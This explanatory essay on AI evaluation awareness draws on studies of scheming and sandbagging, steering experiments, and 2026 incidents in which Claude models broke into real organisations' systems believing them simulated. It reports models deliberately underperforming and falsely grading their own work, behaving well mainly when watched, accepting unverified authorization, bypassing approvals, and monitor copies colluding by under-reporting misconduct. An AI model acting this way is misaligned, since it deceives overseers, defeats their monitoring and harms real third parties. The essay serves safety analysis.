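*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives an example of an AI behaving well only when it thought it was probably being watched. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran the study with OpenAI. The researchers looked for covert actions, such as lying, sabotaging useful work or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one case, they asked OpenAI's model o3 to grade a record of itself deliberately underperforming, and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if anyone found out. Sometimes o3 graded the record honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test. In rare cases, it believed the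 developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and deliberately graded the record falsely.

The researchers then trained models to cite and apply written rules against deception. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a smaller model. But the models also mentioned more often that they were in a test. o3 did so in 4.5% of samples, up from 2.3%, and further experiments showed that this kind of reasoning made it take fewer covert actions.

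The remarks about being tested can't account for most of the improvement, since o3 made them in fewer than one sample in twenty and its covert actions fell by more than twelve percentage points. But a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Safety training also isn't the only source of this awareness. In a separate OpenAI training run meant only to make a model more capable, the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%.

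The models Apollo tested often guessed wrongly what a test was for, and sometimes misbehaved after guessing correctly. A selfish agent with such poor judgement should behave well all the time. That reason for behaving well disappears as models get better at telling tests from real use. A note to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* quotes the evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 already sometimes changed its approach depending on the kind of evaluation.

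One way to find out why a model behaves well is to make it less suspicious that it is being watched and see whether its conduct changes. If its reasons have nothing to do with watchers, its conduct should stay the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports such an experiment. The researchers recorded Mythos 5's internal activity on pairs of contrasting prompts, for example about agents that behave differently when observed and agents that don't. They used the difference between the recordings to find a pattern associated with the idea of observation, then partly suppressed that pattern while the model worked through 200 test scenarios.

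Of the three patterns, one had a clear effect when suppressed. Mythos 5 mentioned tests less often and misbehaved modestly more. It became more willing to accept claims of authorization that it couldn't verify and to bypass steps that required approval, but it still showed little sign of seeking power or trying to preserve itself. In its reasoning, it often noticed the problem but went ahead anyway. Anthropic takes this to mean that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on a concern than to make it notice one.

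The researchers also suppressed five unrelated patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Some of these changed the model's conduct by a comparable amount, so part of the effect could come simply from disturbing the model. Still, the result suggests that Mythos 5 behaves well partly because it suspects someone is watching and partly for other reasons.

More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. Anthropic measured Mythos 5's suspicion by decoding its internal activity in two ways and by asking it afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. Scenarios built from real coding sessions aroused less suspicion than invented ones, though two of the three measures still clearly distinguished them from real use. The measures agreed only weakly. All three were higher for stranger scenarios, and some dangerous situations are bound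 to look strange.

It would be less worrying if the model also suspected a test whenever it faced a dangerous situation in real use. Its behavior in tests would then be a fair sample of its behavior elsewhere, because it would mistakenly act as if it were being watched. Anthropic can't yet say whether this happens, because it has no reliable collection of real high-stakes situations. Outsiders have the same difficulty. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one independent evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

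### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Several incidents in 2026 showed that the mistake can also cause harm. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic checked about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. By then the company had searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

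In all four cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models' task was to break into a fictional network, and they treated the real systems they came across as part of it. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the models held "a false belief about whether the environment was real".

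Some of the models had noticed signs that their targets were real. Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* reports that in two of the four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the target looked genuine but decided that it must still belong to the exercise. According to Qazinform's *Claude mistakes real internet for simulation, breaches systems of three organizations*, Mythos 5 at first recognized that it was considering a real attack, then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that they were fake. A third, newer model concluded that the system it had entered had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

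These cases are hard to explain as models behaving badly because they thought nobody was watching, since they had good reason to think that their testers would read what they did. But the testers had asked for a break-in, so being watched gave the models no reason to hold back. Nor did concern for the victims, whom they believed to be fictional. In the condition above, *rv* was small and the penalty was zero.

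The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the belief itself made the difference. It comes mostly from the models' written reasoning and the developer's own review. The model that stopped was also a different model on a different run, so something other than its belief might explain why. Since the models in these tests ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, the cases don't show how often a released model would do the same.

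They do suggest a better rule than behaving as if watched. Suppose that attacking a real company does 20 times as much harm as abandoning an exercise. A model should stop once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the target is real. A model that was 90% sure it was in a simulation should therefore have stopped, even though it was probably right. The models instead seem to have judged whether the target was more likely to be real or simulated, and to have looked for reasons to prefer the answer that let them finish the task.

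Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", because the incidents had made the company less confident in its overall assessment.

The incidents also point to a danger in trying to persuade a powerful AI that it may be simulated. An AI that cared slightly about people would have less reason to spare them if it came to think most of the people around it were simulated and not conscious. Its decision would then depend more on the reward it expected from the simulators. If it thought the simulators wanted ruthlessness, or didn't care how it treated people, people could be worse off than if it had never considered that it might be simulated.

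### Reasons that don't need a watcher

A developer would therefore like an AI to behave well whether or not it thinks someone is watching, and to be slow to decide that the people affected aren't real. The obvious method is to train it on situations like those in the tests. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misconduct by AI agents. The model did better on that test but not on separate audits it hadn't trained for. The researchers considered this kind of training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much less common.

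The same researchers got better results from training on principles. A model improved more broadly after training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants its models to have, and the company uses it throughout training. Anthropic acknowledges there that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the document.

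Teaching a model values, rather than which answers pass a test, amounts to raising *v* in the calculation instead of *p*. But a developer who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell which has gone up. Apollo Research points out that training against deception could either remove it or teach a model to hide it better, and both would look the same from outside. Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested is one of the few ways to tell them apart, so developers have reason to repeat that experiment with better controls.

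### What models say about Newcomb's problem

A selfish agent that is certain it's alone might still have a reason to behave well if it follows FDT. Its developers may have given it unsupervised work only because they predicted that it wouldn't abuse their trust, a prediction that a CDT agent would ignore. Suppose the work is worth 10 to the agent, or 9 if it behaves well. By the repayment formula, the FDT agent should behave well if its developers could predict its unsupervised conduct correctly more than about 53% of the time.

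It therefore matters which decision theory AI systems follow, and researchers have begun to measure this. In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists 537 of them. Of these, 407 have a correct answer, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, and the other 130 ask what the model itself would favour. The original study found that models that reasoned better about decision theory tended to favour EDT over CDT.

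Anthropic found the same with its own recent models, which also agreed with EDT more often when they had more time to think. But the questions were designed only to separate EDT from CDT, and FDT usually gives the same answer as EDT. To tell EDT and FDT apart, Anthropic looked at 102 cases in which Mythos 5 had explicitly reasoned about FDT or a close relative. In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

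Other tests also suggest that models favor FDT. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that models current in early 2026 took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion problem, a combination that fits FDT but not CDT or the simple version of EDT. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers.

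These answers may reflect what the models have read more than what they would do. In one of Mythos 5's twelve cases, a perfect predictor sends an agent a letter asking for $100 million. If she pays, she will learn that there was no scandal, and if she refuses, she will learn that there is one, which will cost her $150 million. EDT recommends paying, while FDT and CDT recommend refusing because paying can't prevent a scandal. Mythos 5 also refused, but in its reasoning it identified the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled which answer the paper defends, and called that the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

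If models do act on these views, they could also weaken human oversight. Developers sometimes use one copy of a model to check another, and a copy that follows EDT or FDT might overlook misconduct because it expects other copies to do the same for it. Suppose a copy inspects 10% of a model's work and reports only 30% of the misconduct it finds. The chance of a penalty is then 3%, below the 5% threshold, even though the chance of being watched is 10%.

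Training could push models the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment with Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6. Copies of the model played a prisoner's dilemma against one another. Each got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The experimenters compared each answer's score with the others in its group and reinforced the answers that did better than average. If half the group cooperates, a cooperator scores about 0 and a defector about 1, and the gap is roughly the same for any other mix. Training therefore rewards defection until every copy defects and gets nothing.

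Training changed Kimi's opinions as well as its play. Afterwards, it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 questions about what it favoured, 24 answers moved from EDT's side to CDT's, and two moved the other way. Companies are unlikely to train models on anything so close to this game, and the experimenters don't know how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. But an AI that had learned to honour its creators' predictions could lose that disposition in later training without anyone intending it.
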